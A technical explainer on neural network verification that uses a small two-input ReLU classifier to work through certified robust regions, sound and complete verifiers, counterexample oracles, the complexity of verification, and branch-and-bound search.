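# Verifiers that return counterexamples, and how they are used to find certified robust regions of neural networks

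## Robustness, certified regions and the two answers a verifier can give

Neural network verification studies how to prove statements about what a trained network does on whole sets of inputs. A verifier is a program that takes a network, a region of inputs and a property, and tries to prove that the property holds at every point of the region. If the property fails somewhere, some verifiers return an input where it fails, called a counterexample or a witness. Ordinary testing cannot prove that a property holds throughout a region, because it runs the network on one input at a time and even a small region contains infinitely many. Engineers want such a proof where a wrong output is dangerous. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) applied an early verifier to 45 prototype networks for a collision avoidance system on unmanned aircraft. It proved, for example, that the networks always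 advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is far enough away.

For most tasks, nobody can define full correctness. Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, points out that recognising a cat in an image has no mathematical definition, and that this is why people use neural networks for such tasks. One can, however, define robustness as the requirement that small changes to an input leave the prediction unchanged. This requirement makes sense for almost any classifier, and researchers have studied it more than any other property.

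### What a ReLU classifier computes

A feed-forward network passes a list of numbers, its input features, through a series of layers. Each neuron multiplies the values from the previous layer by fixed weights, adds the products and a constant, and applies an activation function to the sum. The usual choice in verification research is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which returns z if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The neuron is called active in the first case and inactive in the second. As long as no neuron switches between the two, the network computes a linear function, so its output consists of linear pieces that meet where neurons switch. A classifier has one output score per class and predicts the class with the highest score.

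It is hard to tell what such a function does from its weights and a few sample outputs. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives two networks with the same wiring, each with two inputs and three hidden neurons. The first computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The second has less tidy weights, such as 0.33 and 1.13, and does not approximate the maximum in general, although three sample runs suggest that it does. It returns 3.049 on (3, 2), 9.026 on (4, 9) and 92.79 on (4, 93), but its weights give about 5.07 on (0, -5), where the maximum is 0. This one counterexample refutes the general claim, which the three runs could not have proved.

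### Margin, radius and box

Let c be the class that the network predicts at a reference input. The margin m(x) at an input x is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class, so the network predicts c wherever the margin is positive. The network is locally robust on a region if the margin is positive at every point in it, or equivalently if the minimum margin there is positive. Verifiers often use the second form because it turns a statement about infinitely many inputs into one minimisation problem. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) sets up the task this way, and any positive lower bound on the minimum is then a certificate of robustness.

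A margin of exactly zero, which is a tie between two classes, counts as a violation here, whereas *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) accepts ties as safe. The choice matters only on the boundary of the safe set.

Robustness in this sense does not imply that the prediction is correct. If the network misclassifies the reference input, a verifier can still prove that the network assigns the same wrong class to every input in the region.

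The region is most often a norm ball, the set of all inputs within some distance of the reference input. In the maximum norm, the distance between two inputs is the largest difference in any single feature, so a ball of radius 0.1 lets every feature change by up to 0.1 at the same time. Other norms give other shapes; Bollig's formal statement of robustness, for instance, limits the sum of all the changes. The maximum norm is convenient because its ball is a box, a region that gives each feature its own interval of allowed values. In general, a box need not be symmetric around the reference input. For example, a lender's model might be robust to wide changes in an applicant's savings, narrow changes in income, and increases in age but no decreases.

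A certified region is a set of inputs on which a verifier has proved the property. The robustness radius is the distance from the reference input to the nearest input that violates the property, so any ball around the reference input with a smaller radius is safe.

### A network small enough to solve by hand

Consider a classifier with two features, x1 and x2, each between -1 and 1, and two classes, A and B. The score of A is always 1. The score of B is the sum of two hidden neurons, ReLU(x1 + x2) and ReLU(x1 - x2). At the reference input (0, 0) the scores are 1 and 0, so the network predicts A, and the margin is

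m(x) = 1 - ReLU(x1 + x2) - ReLU(x1 - x2).

Each neuron is either active or inactive, which gives four possible formulas for the margin.

| Active neurons | Margin |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only the first | 1 - (x1 + x2) |
| Only the second | 1 - (x1 - x2) |
| Both | 1 - 2·x1 |

A ReLU returns the larger of zero and its argument, so the sum of two ReLUs is the largest of the four sums you get by keeping or dropping each argument. The margin at any point is therefore the smallest of the four formulas in the table, and it is positive exactly when x1 + x2, x1 - x2 and 2·x1 are all below 1.

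These three conditions describe the safe set completely. The left half of the square, where x1 is negative, is all safe. To the right of the centre line, the safe part narrows evenly from the full height of the square at x1 = 0 to half that height at x1 = 0.5, and no input with x1 of 0.5 or more is safe. The safe set is therefore a six-sided shape with an area of 2.75, out of 4 for the whole square. Larger networks seldom have a safe set this simple, and nobody can draw one in hundreds of dimensions. This example is useful because we can check every answer against the true safe set.

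On a maximum-norm ball of radius r around (0, 0), each of the three quantities has a maximum of 2r, so the ball is safe as long as 2r is below 1. At r = 0.5, the ball includes the point (0.5, 0), where the margin is 0, so the robustness radius is 0.5.

Suppose a user asks a verifier about two boxes. In the first, x1 and x2 both lie between -0.4 and 0.4. The three quantities reach at most 0.8, so the smallest margin is 0.2 and the correct answer is "proved". In the second, x1 and x2 both lie between -0.6 and 0.6, and a verifier might return the input (0.55, 0.5). The two sums are then 1.05 and 0.05, so both neurons are active and the margin is 1 - 1.05 - 0.05 = -0.1. The network predicts B at that point, so the box is not safe. The user can confirm this by running the network once on that input.

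### Proved, refuted and unknown

Verifiers usually search the region for an input that breaks the property, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains. If no such input exists, the property holds. If one exists, the verifier can return it as a counterexample. A verifier is sound if its "proved" answers are always true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or returns a counterexample.

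An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown" however long it runs. It computes a lower bound on the margin over the region, typically by replacing the network with a simpler set that contains everything the network can do there and possibly more. If the bound is positive, the region is safe. If it is zero or negative, either the region contains a violation or the bound is too loose, and the bound alone does not show which. On the safe box with limit 0.4, interval arithmetic ignores the link between the two sums, so it gives a lower bound of -0.6 and the verifier answers "unknown". *Cascading Robustness Verification* (Sidibomma, 2026) describes incomplete methods as trading completeness for speed.

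Not all papers define these terms the same way, so anyone comparing papers has to check which definition each one uses. Szász and colleagues call a verifier complete if it confirms every true property, even if it never produces a counterexample. Under that definition, a program that looks for bad inputs and answers "true" whenever it finds none is complete, though unsound.

An adversarial attack is a heuristic search for a counterexample. Many attacks follow the gradient of the network's scores from the reference input towards a lower margin, then run the network at the points they reach. Finding a counterexample proves that the network is not robust around that input. In *Certified Learning under Distribution Shift*, Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues (2026) argue that it is invalid to infer robustness from a failed attack, because a heuristic search does not examine every input. *Generalised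 Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (2026), which deals with paraphrased text, similarly recommends that researchers report a failed attack together with the search procedure used, and not offer it as evidence of robustness.

| Method | Safe region | Unsafe region |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | Cannot prove it | Sometimes finds a counterexample |
| Incomplete verifier | Sometimes proves it | Answers "unknown" |
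| Complete verifier | Proves it, given time | Finds a counterexample, given time |

*E-Globe* (2026) counts gradient-based attacks among the incomplete verifiers. Separating them from relaxations is more useful here, because attacks cannot prove robustness and relaxations cannot produce counterexamples. Any input that an attack tries gives an upper bound on the smallest margin in the region, and a relaxation gives a lower bound. *E-Globe* tightens both bounds and stops when the upper bound falls below zero, which yields a counterexample, or when the lower bound rises above zero, which yields a proof. While zero lies between them, the query is open.

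Tools often combine an attack and a verifier in one program. *Proving Termination and Correctness of the Partitioning Engine* (Davis, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes VERAPAK, a verifier with a separate attack component. That component only proposes points, within a fixed budget, and VERAPAK runs the actual network on each point before accepting it as a counterexample. It never declares a region safe because an attack failed.

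*Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries* (2026) compares the claims about a network that attacks and proofs can support. Accuracy under attack is an average that already allows for some failures, so one more adversarial example does not contradict it. A certified claim covers every input within a stated radius, so a single counterexample inside that radius disproves it.

### Why definite answers are expensive

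For ReLU networks, deciding whether a region contains a counterexample is NP-complete. A problem is in NP if every "yes" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP. No known algorithm solves them all quickly, and a fast algorithm for one would give a fast algorithm for all the others.

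Katz and colleagues stated the result in 2017. They encoded 3-SAT, a standard NP-complete problem about true and false variables, as a question about a network. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in both halves of the argument. To show that the problem is in NP, Katz and colleagues used the bad input itself as the guess, without showing that it can be written with a short list of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead guess which neurons are active. Every formula in the network is then linear, so linear programming can find a suitable input or rule one out in polynomial time. In the example above, guessing that both neurons are active reduces the query with limit 0.6 to a search for a point with x1 of at least 0.5 and both sums non-negative.

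The hardness proof needs a small piece of network that forces a real-valued input to behave like a true or false value. The original piece also accepted some values strictly between 0 and 1, so Sälzer and Lange replaced it with one that outputs zero only when the input is 0 or 1.

Their proof also locates the difficulty. With a fixed limit on the number of ReLUs, the problem becomes solvable in polynomial time, so the cost comes from the combinations of active and inactive neurons. The example has two neurons and four combinations. The collision avoidance networks have 300 ReLUs each, which allows about 10^90. A verifier rarely has to visit them all, and Katz and colleagues found that their search could ignore many of the ReLUs. The worst case remains, however, and simpler networks do not escape it:

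- *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) proves hardness for one hidden layer and a single output that has to stay on one side of a threshold, which is the form of the two-input example.
- Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, prove that the problem is still NP-complete when no hidden layer has more than four neurons.

It is easier to give evidence that a region is unsafe than that it is safe. "Every input in the region is safe" is the negation of the NP question, and *Robustness Verification in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2024) shows that deciding it in the maximum norm is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP have short evidence for their "no" answers, which here is a counterexample. No one knows a form of evidence for safety that is always short, and most complexity theorists expect that none exists.

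Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when two tools disagree in this annual competition, the organisers accept a claimed violation only if the tool claiming it supplies a valid counterexample. Either definite answer earns ten points if correct, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing.

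A complete verifier is guaranteed to reach an answer only if it has unlimited time, so under a time limit it can also end without one. The competition caps each set of related queries at six hours in total, enough for six queries of an hour each or a hundred of 3.6 minutes. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) notes that hard properties often remain too difficult to verify on reasonable budgets, despite considerable progress in complete verification.

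### From one query to a search

All of this assumes that the user already has a region to check. Often the user wants to find the region, and one query settles only whether one candidate is safe. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes, for example, the standard approach to finding a robustness radius, which is to call a verifier repeatedly with different radii, usually in a binary search. A box takes more choices than a ball because it has two limits per feature, which makes four limits in the two-input example and 1,568 for an image of 28 by 28 pixels.

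The extra choices can lead to a larger safe region. In the example, the safe set has an area of 2.75, but any safe ball around (0, 0) has an area below 1. The box with x1 from -1 to 0.4 and x2 from -0.5 to 0.5 has an area of 1.4, and it is safe because the three quantities reach only 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8 on it.

Programs that search for such regions use the verifier as an oracle, a subroutine that they query with one region after another without relying on its internals. Their next step depends on the answer. Suppose the oracle refutes the box with limit 0.6 by returning (0.55, 0.5). The robustness radius is then at most 0.55. Every other region that contains this point is also unsafe, so the search can discard it without another call. Any safe box around (0, 0) must end below 0.55 in x1 or below 0.5 in x2, so the search can cut the box in either of those directions.

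An answer of "unknown" for the same box supports none of these steps. Interval arithmetic gives that answer both for the box with limit 0.6 and for the one with limit 0.4, which is safe. A search can respond by shrinking the box, splitting it or computing a tighter bound, but it has no grounds for discarding anything. The question is therefore what a search can do with a counterexample that it cannot do with "unknown", and whether the additional certified region justifies the extra computation.

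## What the oracle must guarantee, and which counterexample it returns

The search and the verifier are usually separate programs. A contract defines what each of the verifier's answers means, so the search can use any verifier that meets the contract. Most contracts don't specify which counterexample the verifier returns from an unsafe region, although whether the search finishes can depend on this choice.

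### Queries and answers

A query consists of a network, a region, a property and a time limit. In the competition that Ladner and colleagues describe, the network is a file in ONNX, a common exchange format for trained models, and a second file gives the region and the property in the VNN-LIB language. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines the current version of this language. In it, a VNN-LIB file declares the network's inputs and outputs, with their number types and dimensions, and then lists constraints on them. The file does not contain the network, so the verifier can work on the same network file that engineers deploy. A region search can therefore keep the network file and the output constraints, and change only the input limits between queries.

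The constraints describe a counterexample to the property. For the box with limit 0.6 in the two-input example, they require x1 and x2 to lie between -0.6 and 0.6, and the score of B to be at least the score of A. With more than two classes, the last constraint becomes a list of alternatives, one for each class that could overtake the predicted one. If no input satisfies all the constraints, the verifier answers "unsat", short for unsatisfiable, which means the property holds. If some input does, the verifier answers "sat" and returns that input. It may also answer "unknown", run out of time or crash.

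A "sat" answer is easier to check than an "unsat" answer, because one run of the network is enough. The organisers of the 2026 competition checked each counterexample by taking only its input and recomputing the outputs, ignoring any that the tool had listed. "Unsat" answers have no such routine check. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) mentions requiring proofs for them only as a longer-term goal. A search can therefore confirm every counterexample, but it usually has to rely on "unsat" answers without checking them.

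### The contract

VERAPAK, the tool that Davis and colleagues study, allows its verifier to be swapped for another, so they had to specify what any verifier must guarantee. In their formulation, the verifier takes a region and returns a confidence between 0 and 1 that the region is safe. It may also return a witness. Every verifier must meet three conditions.

| Condition | Requirement | What a search can do because of it |
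|---|---|---|
| Complete safety | If the confidence is 1, every input in the region is safe | Add the region to the certified set |
| Complete unsafety | If the confidence is 0, every input in the region is unsafe | Mark the whole region as unsafe |
| Witness validity | Any witness lies in the region and violates the property | Rule out every other region that contains the witness |

If a verifier declares a region safe when part of it is not, the certified region may contain violations that the search never detects. Invalid witnesses do less harm. If the witness does not actually violate the property, the search discards regions that may be safe. The certified region is still safe but may be smaller than necessary, so any claim that it is the largest possible may be false. If the witness lies outside the queried region, shrinking the region to exclude it may change nothing, and the search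 may repeat the same query. A search can prevent both problems by checking that the witness lies inside the queried region and then running the network on it to confirm the violation.

Davis and colleagues use the word "unsafe" in two senses, which makes complete unsafety easy to misread. In their description of VERAPAK, a region is unsafe if it contains at least one violating input, but in the contract, a confidence of 0 means that every input violates the property. Their formal model gives the answer UNSAFE in both cases. The box with limit 0.6 contains the witness (0.55, 0.5), but the unsafe part has an area of only 0.13 out of 1.44, so counting the whole box as unsafe would overstate the unsafe area by a factor of 11. A map of safe and unsafe parts therefore has to record whether it contains a proof about a whole region or only a single violating input. VERAPAK splits a region further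 if it contains a known witness.

None of the three conditions requires a definite answer. A program that answers "unknown" to every query satisfies them all. Davis and colleagues prove that VERAPAK's search would still terminate with such a program, because the search can split a region only a limited number of times. The conditions therefore prevent wrong results but don't ensure useful ones. To show that a certified box is maximal, a search needs a refutation for every direction in which it could widen the box. If it gets "unknown" instead, it can report only that it failed to certify anything larger.

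### Why a timeout is not a proof

A time limit guarantees that every call to the oracle ends. But a verifier that runs out of time returns no counterexample, so a search that checks only for counterexamples will wrongly treat the region as certified.

*A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) distinguishes two kinds of query. For a counterexample query, the oracle returns a counterexample if it can find one, so an empty answer means only that it found none. For a correctness query, the oracle must return a counterexample whenever one exists, so an empty answer proves that there are none. A complete verifier answers the correctness query if it finishes. If it stops early without a counterexample, it has answered only the counterexample query.

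Suppose a binary search for the robustness radius in the two-input example, which is 0.5, queries a radius of 0.6. The verifier times out, and the search records the timeout as a proof. It then tries only radii between 0.6 and 1. Those balls all contain violations, so the verifier can correctly refute each one the search tries, and the search converges to 0.6 as its certified radius. This is 20% too large, and no later answer contradicts it.

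The opposite mistake, treating the timeout as a refutation, is less serious. The search moves on to smaller balls, and any ball it then certifies is safe, but it can't claim that the radius is below 0.6. To avoid both mistakes, a search can store the largest radius the verifier has proved and the smallest it has refuted, and leave both unchanged after a timeout. The radii between them at the end remain undecided.

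### Four kinds of counterexample

An unsafe region usually contains infinitely many counterexamples. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) distinguishes two types of verifier by which one they return. An early-exit verifier stops at the first violating input it finds. An optimal verifier returns an input that violates the property most, which for robustness means an input with the lowest margin. In a region search, it is also natural to return the violating input nearest to the reference input, or the one furthest in a chosen direction, such as the one with the smallest x1. On the box with limit 0.6, these four choices give different information.

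| Counterexample | Possible answer | What a search learns |
|---|---|---|
| Any violating input | (0.55, 0.5) | The robustness radius is at most 0.55 |
| Nearest to the reference input | (0.5, 0) | The robustness radius is exactly 0.5 |
| Lowest margin | (0.6, 0) | The lowest margin in the box is -0.2, and the radius is at most 0.6 |
| Smallest x1 | (0.4, 0.6) | Every input in the box with x1 below 0.4 is safe |

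An arbitrary counterexample takes the least computation, because the verifier can stop at the first one it finds. For the other three, the verifier must find a violating input and also prove that no better one exists. On ReLU networks it can do this with a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The constraints describe the network and the region, and only the quantity to minimise changes between the three, being the margin, the distance or x1. Boetius and colleagues noted in 2023 that early-exit verifiers were widely available but optimal verifiers were not.

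The additional proof can be worth the extra computation. When the verifier shows that (0.4, 0.6) has the smallest x1 of all violating inputs in the box, it also certifies everything in the box to the left of that point. Without another query, the search can move the right-hand side of the box to just below 0.4 and keep the other three sides. The resulting safe box has an area of almost 1.2, which is larger than the area of any safe ball.

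If the oracle returns the nearest counterexample, a radius search also needs only one call. A nearest counterexample exists here because a tie counts as a violation. If ties were safe, there would be violating inputs at distances above 0.5 and arbitrarily close to it, but none at 0.5 itself, so none would be nearest.

The lowest margin measures how badly the property fails, but it may not help locate the boundary of the safe set. In the example, every point on the right-hand edge of the box has the lowest margin, so the optimal verifier returns a point at distance 0.6. The refutation alone already implied that the radius was at most 0.6. The arbitrary counterexample (0.55, 0.5) has a higher margin but gives a tighter bound on the radius.

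### Counterexample-guided synthesis

Computer scientists have studied the interaction between a search and a counterexample oracle most thoroughly in program synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that meet a specification. In counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a learner proposes a candidate program and a verifier looks for a behaviour that violates the specification. If the verifier finds one, the learner proposes another candidate that is consistent with all the examples so far. These steps repeat until the verifier finds no violation.

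Jha and Seshia model each program as the set of behaviours it allows. The specification is a target set, and a counterexample is an element of the candidate program that lies outside the target. The oracle in a region search uses the same definition, with a region as the candidate and the network's safe set as the target.

The earlier paper *Are There Good Mistakes?* (Jha and Seshia, 2014) contains an example that is almost a box search. The learner has to find the rectangle with corners at (-1, -1) and (1, 1) on the grid of integer points, and its first candidate is the whole grid. If the oracle always returns the counterexample closest to the origin, it may return (0, 2), (0, -2), (2, 0) and (-2, 0), which fix the four sides. If the oracle returns arbitrary points outside the rectangle, it is less obvious that the learner will succeed.

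Their general results rest on these assumptions:

- The examples are natural numbers, and their order defines which counterexample is smaller.
- The candidates form an infinite list of sets, and for each set a program can decide which numbers belong to it.
- The learner receives counterexamples and also positive examples, which are members of the target. In the long run it sees every member.
- The learner succeeds if, after finitely many rounds, it settles on the correct set and never changes it again. It does not have to know that it has succeeded.

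A learner with unlimited memory can store every example, while one with finite memory can keep only its current candidate and a fixed amount of other information. Jha and Seshia ask which families of sets a learner can learn with each kind of oracle, and compare the results with those for an oracle that returns arbitrary counterexamples.

| Counterexamples returned | Learner with finite memory | Learner with unlimited memory |
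|---|---|---|
| The smallest | Equally powerful | Equally powerful |
| Only those below a fixed bound | Less powerful | Less powerful |
| Only those smaller than some earlier positive example | Succeeds on some families where the arbitrary oracle fails, and fails on others | Less powerful |

The oracle need not return the smallest counterexample, because the learner can find it from any counterexample. Suppose the oracle returns 40. The smallest counterexample is at most 40, so the learner can query the members of its candidate up to 40 in increasing order, each as a single-element set, and take the first one the oracle rejects. This needs at most 41 extra queries and very little memory.

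An oracle that returns only counterexamples below a fixed bound can miss the one that identifies the target. Consider a family that contains the set of all natural numbers and, for every k, the set of all natural numbers except k. The learner cannot tell from positive examples alone which set is the target, because the missing number might be one that has not come up yet. If the learner proposes the set of all natural numbers, an unrestricted oracle either accepts it or returns the missing number k. An oracle limited to counterexamples below 1,000 never returns k if k is 1,000 or more. Similarly, an attack that searches only part of a region misses any counterexample outside that part.

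The result for counterexamples smaller than an earlier positive example is more surprising, because restricting the oracle can help the learner. A learner with finite memory forgets most of the positive examples, but the oracle's answers still depend on them. If the learner proposes a single number that it knows is wrong and the oracle returns that number as a counterexample, some earlier positive example must have been larger. By repeating this with larger numbers, the learner can find an upper limit on the examples it has forgotten, and in the family that Jha and Seshia construct, it can then recover them. A learner with unlimited memory doesn't need this method.

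If there are finitely many candidates, the loop always ends, because every counterexample eliminates at least one of them, but it may take a long time. Jha and Seshia show that the loop needs at least as many examples as the teaching dimension of the family of candidates, which is the number a helpful teacher would need to single out the candidate that is hardest to identify. In the worst case, this is one less than the number of candidates. They also prove that finding a solution with the fewest possible queries is NP-hard.

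Much of this does not carry over to continuous regions. On the integer grid, a counterexample at x = 2 moves the side of the rectangle to x = 1, the next value down. Real numbers have no next value down, so excluding a counterexample may barely move the boundary. The learner's method for finding the smallest counterexample also fails, because infinitely many inputs lie closer to the reference input than any given counterexample. Computers store only finitely many numbers, so the search would still terminate in principle, but there are about a billion single-precision numbers between 0 and 1, and eliminating them one at a time would take too long to be practical. Jha and Seshia compare which sets a learner can find at all, while a region search also has to limit the number of queries.

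### A loop that never ends

Boetius and colleagues give a small example of what can go wrong with real-valued inputs. They study counterexample-guided repair, which changes a network's parameters until the network satisfies a property. In each round, the algorithm minimizes an objective function over the parameters that satisfy the property on every counterexample found so far, then runs a verifier on the resulting network.

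The example model has one parameter θ and computes θ - x. The goal is to minimize the absolute value of θ while keeping the output at least 0 for every x between 0 and 1, so the best solution is θ = 1. The algorithm starts at θ = 0, where the absolute value is smallest, and any x above 0 is then a counterexample.

Suppose that in round N the verifier returns x = 1/2 - 1/(N+2). The first counterexample is 1/6, and the smallest parameter that handles it is θ = 1/6. The second is 1/4, so θ becomes 1/4, and the third is 0.3, so θ becomes 0.3. Every counterexample is larger than the current θ and therefore valid. θ keeps rising towards 1/2 but never reaches it, and even θ = 1/2 would not be enough.

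The verifier in this example is sound and complete, and it satisfies every condition in the VERAPAK contract. The loop fails only because each counterexample provides so little information. An optimal verifier would return x = 1 in the first round, since the output is lowest there. The algorithm would then set θ = 1, and the next call would prove the property.

Boetius and colleagues prove that, for some simple models, repair always terminates if the oracle returns the worst counterexample. If the output is linear in the input and the region is a box, for example, a worst counterexample always exists at a corner. A box has finitely many corners, and once the algorithm has handled a corner, that corner cannot be a counterexample again. The argument also covers single ReLU neurons, but not whole networks, whose worst counterexample can lie anywhere in the region and can move when the parameters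 change. For networks, repair with worst counterexamples can run forever on unbounded regions, and whether it always ends on bounded regions is an open question.

### Early-exit verifiers in practice

To test whether the problem occurs in real repairs, Boetius and colleagues modified ERAN, a verifier that combines bounds on the neurons with mixed-integer programming. In early-exit mode it stopped at the first clear violation, and in optimal mode it ran until it proved that no input caused a worse violation. They ran both modes on collision avoidance networks, a handwritten-digit classifier, small networks that locate entries in a database, and a small network that predicts whether two particles collide.

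| Networks | Successful repairs, early exit | Successful repairs, worst counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 100% | 82.5% |
| Handwritten digits | 100% | 96% |
| Database lookup | 92% | 92% |
| Particle collisions | 90% | 90% |

On the larger networks, those for collision avoidance and digits, worst counterexamples more often led to a repair in fewer rounds. But each round took longer, and early exit was faster overall in most cases. The optimal mode's additional failures on these networks were timeouts at the three-hour limit per repair. None of the failed repairs ran for the very large number of rounds that an endless loop would produce.

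A gradient-based attack can find counterexamples with even less computation than the early-exit verifier. The verifier is then called only when the attack finds nothing more. For the digit classifier, this combination was the fastest method in 70% of cases, compared with 26% for the early-exit verifier alone and none for the optimal verifier alone. The attack generally found no counterexamples for the collision avoidance networks, so the benefit depends on the network.

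The repair method required the network to satisfy the property at each counterexample with 0.0001 to spare, which may help to explain why no loop ran for ever. In the one-parameter example, this requirement would raise θ by at least 0.0001 in every round, so the loop would end after at most about 10,000 rounds, whatever the verifier returned. The proof of non-termination would not apply, because it needs steps that shrink towards zero. For real networks this is only a plausible explanation, since the experiments did not test it separately.

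### The same failure in a radius search

A radius search changes the region instead of the network, but it can fail in the same way as repair. Suppose a search in the two-input example starts with a radius of 0.6. Whenever the oracle returns a counterexample, the search shrinks the ball until that point lies on its boundary, then checks all inputs strictly closer to the reference input than that point.

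Suppose the oracle returns the counterexample (0.55 + 0.05/N, 0) in round N. The first is at distance 0.6, the second at 0.575 and the third at about 0.567. Each violates the property, because x1 is above 0.5, and each lies in the region that the search has just queried. The distances approach 0.55, which is larger than the robustness radius of 0.5, so the search never reaches a safe ball that it could certify.

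In a radius search, the worst counterexamples lie on the right-hand edge of the ball, so shrinking the ball to exclude one removes only its surface. The search makes almost no progress, although a worst counterexample ends the repair loop at once.

If the oracle can return any counterexample, a search can guarantee progress by shrinking the ball past the returned point, for example to 90% of that point's distance from the center. Even if every counterexample lies on the ball's surface, where it helps least, the radius falls from 0.6 to 0.54 and then to 0.486, which the oracle proves safe. No counterexample is closer than the robustness radius, so the final radius is always at least 90% of the robustness radius. A smaller cut gives a more accurate result but may need more queries.

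Bisection achieves any desired accuracy, regardless of which counterexamples the oracle returns. The search keeps one radius known to be safe, initially 0, and one known to be unsafe, initially 0.6, and queries the midpoint. In the example, the oracle proves 0.3 and 0.45 safe and refutes 0.525. Each definite answer at least halves the gap, so ten of them bring it below 0.0006. A counterexample closer than the midpoint reduces the gap further.

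Bisection works because balls around the same input are nested, so a proof for one radius covers every smaller radius and a refutation covers every larger one. Boxes need not be nested. One can be wider in x1 and another in x2, so a proof or refutation of the first may leave the second undecided. The position of a counterexample therefore matters more in a box search than in bisection.

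## How a complete verifier arrives at a proof or a counterexample

A region search may call its oracle hundreds of times, so its total running time depends on how each call works. Most complete verifiers use branch and bound. They compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole region, and if that bound does not settle the query, they split the query into smaller ones and compute a bound for each. Ladner and colleagues found that the best tools in the 2026 competition all combined branch and bound with fast bound propagation on graphics processors.

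### From the first attack to the last branch

A verifier usually starts with an attack, because an attack takes little compute and one success ends the query. The most common attack, projected gradient descent, follows the gradient in steps and moves the point back to the edge of the region whenever it leaves. On the two-input box with limit 0.6, an attack that starts at (0.1, 0) moves right until it reaches (0.6, 0), where the margin is -0.2. An attack that starts at (-0.3, 0) does not move, because both neurons are inactive there and the gradient is zero, so attacks usually try many starting points.

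If the attack fails, the verifier uses bound propagation to compute, layer by layer, a lower limit l and an upper limit u for the input z of every neuron. If both limits have the same sign, the neuron is stable, meaning that it stays active or stays inactive throughout the region and so computes a linear function there. If l is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier replaces its ReLU with a relaxation. The triangle relaxation allows every output a between the ReLU and the straight line that joins its values at l and u, so a is at most u(z - l)/(u - l).

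These limits give a lower bound on the margin over the region. If the bound is positive, the region is safe. Otherwise, the input at which the bound is lowest is a natural candidate for a counterexample. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) shows how to find this input with almost no extra computation. Bound propagation already yields a linear function of the input features that never exceeds the margin. To minimise this function over a box, the verifier sets each feature to its upper limit if its coefficient is negative and to its lower limit otherwise. It then runs the real network on that input. If the real margin is zero or negative, the input is a counterexample. If not, the input is spurious, meaning that it violates the property only in the relaxed network.

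After a spurious counterexample, the verifier splits the query. It can pick an unstable neuron and consider the inputs that make z non-negative separately from those that make it negative. The neuron is linear in each case, so its relaxation error disappears. The verifier can instead split the interval of one input feature in two.

```
attack the region
if the attack finds x with margin(x) <= 0:  return x           <- COUNTEREXAMPLE

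open = { the whole region, with no signs fixed }
while open is not empty:
    if the time limit has passed:           return "unknown"
    take a subproblem S out of open
    b = lower bound on the margin over S
    if b > 0:                               S is proved; take the next one
    x = the input where the bound is lowest
    attack again from x
    if x or a point the attack reaches
       has margin <= 0:                     return that point  <- COUNTEREXAMPLE
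    if S has few unstable neurons left:
        x = exact minimiser of the margin over S
        if margin(x) <= 0:                  return x           <- COUNTEREXAMPLE
        otherwise:                          S is proved; take the next one
    split S on a neuron's sign or an input interval
    put both halves into open

return "proved"                                                <- PROOF
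```

The verifier can return a counterexample at several points in the algorithm, but it can return a proof only at the end, when no subproblem remains open. Any input in the original region that violates the property is a counterexample, even if it does not satisfy the signs fixed in the current branch.

Some tools skip the repeated attacks and check only the suspect input. Others run the attack and the branching in parallel.

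Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) explain in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* that the algorithm must finish if it splits on neurons' signs and has unlimited time. A network has finitely many neurons, and once a branch has fixed all their signs, linear programming can decide that branch, as in the proof by Sälzer and Lange.

### The two-input example at radius 0.4

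On the box with limit 0.4, both x1 + x2 and x1 - x2 range from -0.8 to 0.8, so both neurons are unstable. The triangle relaxation gives each neuron's output an upper bound of 0.5z + 0.4, where z is the neuron's input. The two bounds sum to x1 + 0.8, which is at most 1.2. The margin is 1 minus the sum of the outputs, so its lower bound is -0.2 and the first attempt fails. The suspect input is (0.4, -0.4), but the real margin there is 0.2, so the counterexample is spurious.

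| Subproblem | Largest possible sum of the two ReLUs | Lower bound on the margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole box | 1.2 | -0.2 | Split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 negative | 0.8 | 0.2 | Proved |
| x1 + x2 non-negative | 1.2 | -0.2 | Split on x1 - x2 |
| Both non-negative | 0.8 | 0.2 | Proved |
| x1 + x2 non-negative, x1 - x2 negative | 0.8 | 0.2 | Proved |

The proof takes five bound computations. On the box with limit 0.6, the verifier needs only one, even without an attack. The relaxation gives a lower bound of -0.8 there, and the real margin at the suspect input, (0.6, -0.6), is -0.2, so that input is a counterexample.

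For a ball of radius r, the relaxation without splitting gives an upper bound of 3r on the sum, so the verifier can prove radii below 1/3. With splitting, the bound falls to 2r and the verifier can prove every radius below 1/2. Splitting takes four extra bound computations and raises the largest area the verifier can certify from 0.44 to almost 1.

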